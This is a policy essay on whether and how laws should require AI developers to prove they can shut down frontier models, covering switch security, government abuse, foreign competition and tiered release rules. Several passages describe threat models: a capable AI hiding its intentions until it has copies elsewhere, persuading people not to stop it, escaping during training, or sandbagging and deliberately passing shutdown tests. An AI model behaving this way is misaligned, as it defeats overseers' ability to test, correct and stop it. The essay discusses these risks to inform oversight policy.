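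Every developer that hosts a model can already turn it off, so attackers have a target whether or not the law requires a switch. The law might make this target more attractive by standardizing the shutdown procedure. It would add much more danger if it gave a government office a direct electronic connection to every developer's switch. Officials don't need that connection, because they can send an order to the company's staff, who check that it is genuine before carrying it out.

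The developer can also require two people to approve a full shutdown. Suppose five employees hold the authority, and an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each one's account. If one account is enough to order a shutdown, the attacker has about a 23% chance of success. If the system requires two, the chance falls to about 2%. The second approval would rarely delay a shutdown in an emergency. If each of the five answers a call within five minutes 80% of the time, at least two will answer within five minutes more than 99% of the time. These figures assume that the accounts are independent, so one administrator who could reset all five passwords would undo most of the benefit.

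An independent test should also cover misuse of the shutdown switch, since a switch that hasn't been tested against hijacking may be as unreliable as an untested one. Testers could try to trigger it with a forged order, then measure how quickly the developer restores the service after an improper shutdown.

#### Government abuse

Suppose an official threatens to shut down a popular chatbot a week before an election because of its answers about a candidate. The company might change the answers without waiting for an order.

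The June 2026 withdrawal showed that such power has few limits. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Klaassen and Frazier find that new proposals for kill switches leave similar questions open, including who may order a shutdown and what would justify one. Colgan and colleagues, however, argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. A demonstration before release can show how to stop a system, but lawmakers still have to settle who may order a shutdown and on what evidence.

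A law could make developers prove that their switches work without giving officials any right to use them. But officials could also abuse the power to approve releases by withholding permission until a company did them a favor.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the government should be able to block releases, but only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also asks for protection against political favoritism. According to Stanton, Amodei's November plan adds a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Published test criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would be sensible parts of such a process.

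These protections might fail under a government determined to ignore them. But leaving the law as it is wouldn't prevent abuse either, because in June officials found an export law that served their purpose. Lieu's office calls that use of the law awkward and says the bill would create a clear process. Without any government role, company executives, who have interests of their own, would decide whether to stop a model.

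#### Losing ground to foreign developers

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the reason, which was that American superintelligences would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a strong argument against expecting much from a British rule. A British regulator could make a company prove that it can stop serving a model to British customers, but could do little about an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory in California.

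In the United States, the same argument supports a requirement, because American law applies to the companies with the most capable models. It also suggests that countries need to act together. By the end of November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, according to VandeHei and Allen.

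American critics worry more about China. If the best Chinese models are 3 to 12 months behind, a two-week delay to an American release would use up 4% to 15% of the lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because the developer could continue its research while it waited. A requirement that also halted training or internal use would shrink the lead more.

Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with measures to slow China down: export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on remote access to data centers, and better security for model weights. These measures might preserve the American lead, but they wouldn't make Chinese models easier to stop. Governments would need an agreement to do that. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a research organization, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify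 them. A shutdown test might be a good place to start, because a company can show a foreign observer that a model has stopped without revealing the model's weights.

### Models that no switch could contain

Some people object that a containment requirement is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, half of US adults said development should be paused. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI supports the kill switch bill but says addressing the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI requires more work.

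Some argue that a sufficiently capable system would anticipate any attempt to stop it. It could hide its intentions until it had copies elsewhere, or persuade the people who could shut it down not to. Developers could not count on learning from the first failure, because there might be nobody left who could correct it.

VandeHei and Allen reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI's leaders have also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insists that developers must keep building smarter AI.

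Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

No shutdown test can settle this disagreement, because the models that worry the critics most might pass the test on purpose. A precondition can still put the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can design a convincing test for a certain kind of model, the developer can't release it. The requirement would then amount to a ban on such models, and lawmakers should say so instead of leaving a regulator to discover it.

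It would be only a ban on release, however. Someone who thinks a model could escape during training has to argue for stopping the training, because a rule about release would come too late.

### Four ways to write the rule

Lawmakers could require nothing, require developers to maintain a working shutdown system, require the same proof of containment before every frontier release, or require more proof as models become more capable and releases harder to reverse. In the table, the last two options are assumed to include tests of the fallback and of the shutdown switch's security.

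| Objection | No requirement | Standing duty | Same precondition for all | Precondition that tightens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and delay | Meets it | Mostly meets it | Meets it poorly | Mostly meets it, because weaker models face light checks |
| False assurance and neglect of prevention | Leaves companies' own claims untested | Meets it poorly, since the switch may work only on paper | Partly meets it, but one pass covers very different models | Meets it better, because a more capable model needs a new and harder test |
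| Disruption | Leaves fallbacks to customers | Partly meets it, if the duty covers fallbacks | Mostly meets it | Mostly meets it |
| Attackers seizing the switch | Leaves existing switches untested | Partly meets it | Mostly meets it | Mostly meets it |
| Government abuse | Leaves officials free to improvise | Mostly meets it, if officials get no power to order shutdowns | Partly meets it, with deadlines and appeals | Partly meets it, though setting thresholds adds discretion |
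| Foreign competition | Meets it | Mostly meets it | Meets it poorly | Partly meets it |
| Some models are uncontainable | Does not meet it | Does not meet it | Partly meets it, by blocking release when the proof fails | Partly meets it, and can set a level at which no existing proof is enough |

Having no requirement was easier to defend a few years ago. Amodei argues that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks, because nobody knew what form they would take. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. The incidents of 2026 support him at least on shutdown, because they gave concrete examples of what a developer needs to be able to stop.

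A standing duty, as in the kill switch bill, is the least burdensome way to close the legal gap. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill, saying that advanced models should never be deployed "without a reliable off switch". The bill would not ensure that, because it requires no test before deployment. It would still be better than current law as a first step, particularly if Congress added regular tests.

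A uniform precondition would be simple, and developers could not argue about which level applied to them. But the regulator would have to set one standard for both a model that drafts emails and a model that can break into a bank's network. A standard suited to the email model would be far too weak for the other, while one strict enough for the dangerous model would burden many harmless products and give critics like Sacks a good argument for repealing it.

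The tightening precondition seems the best of the four. It might look like this:

| What the model can do | The developer and its partners keep the weights | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Little that existing software and models can't | Signed statement and automatic shutdown tests | The developer's own tests after hostile fine-tuning |
| Cause serious harm if it fails or someone misuses it | Independent test of the halt, the fallback and the staff's response | Independent tests after hostile fine-tuning, and no release if the model becomes dangerous |
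| Possibly defeat or deceive the test | No release until there is a better way to prove control | No release |

This resembles what some developers say they want. Amodei compares today's models to aircraft, cars and drugs, and expects that future ones may need stricter treatment, closer to that given to nuclear weapons material. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds follow the same logic, but the writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair until somebody specifies the thresholds and gives an outsider the authority to enforce them.

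Setting the thresholds would be the hardest part. A developer would have a reason to make its model look less capable than it is, and a model that recognizes the tests might underperform on them. A regulator could reduce this problem by placing a model in a higher level if its developer spent much more computing power on it than on its predecessor, unless tests clearly showed otherwise. The regulator would also need the power to move a model up a level after release, because users often discover abilities that testers missed. The developer of a hosted model could then take the harder test or withdraw the model. Weights that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled, so any doubt about a model's level should count against publishing its weights.
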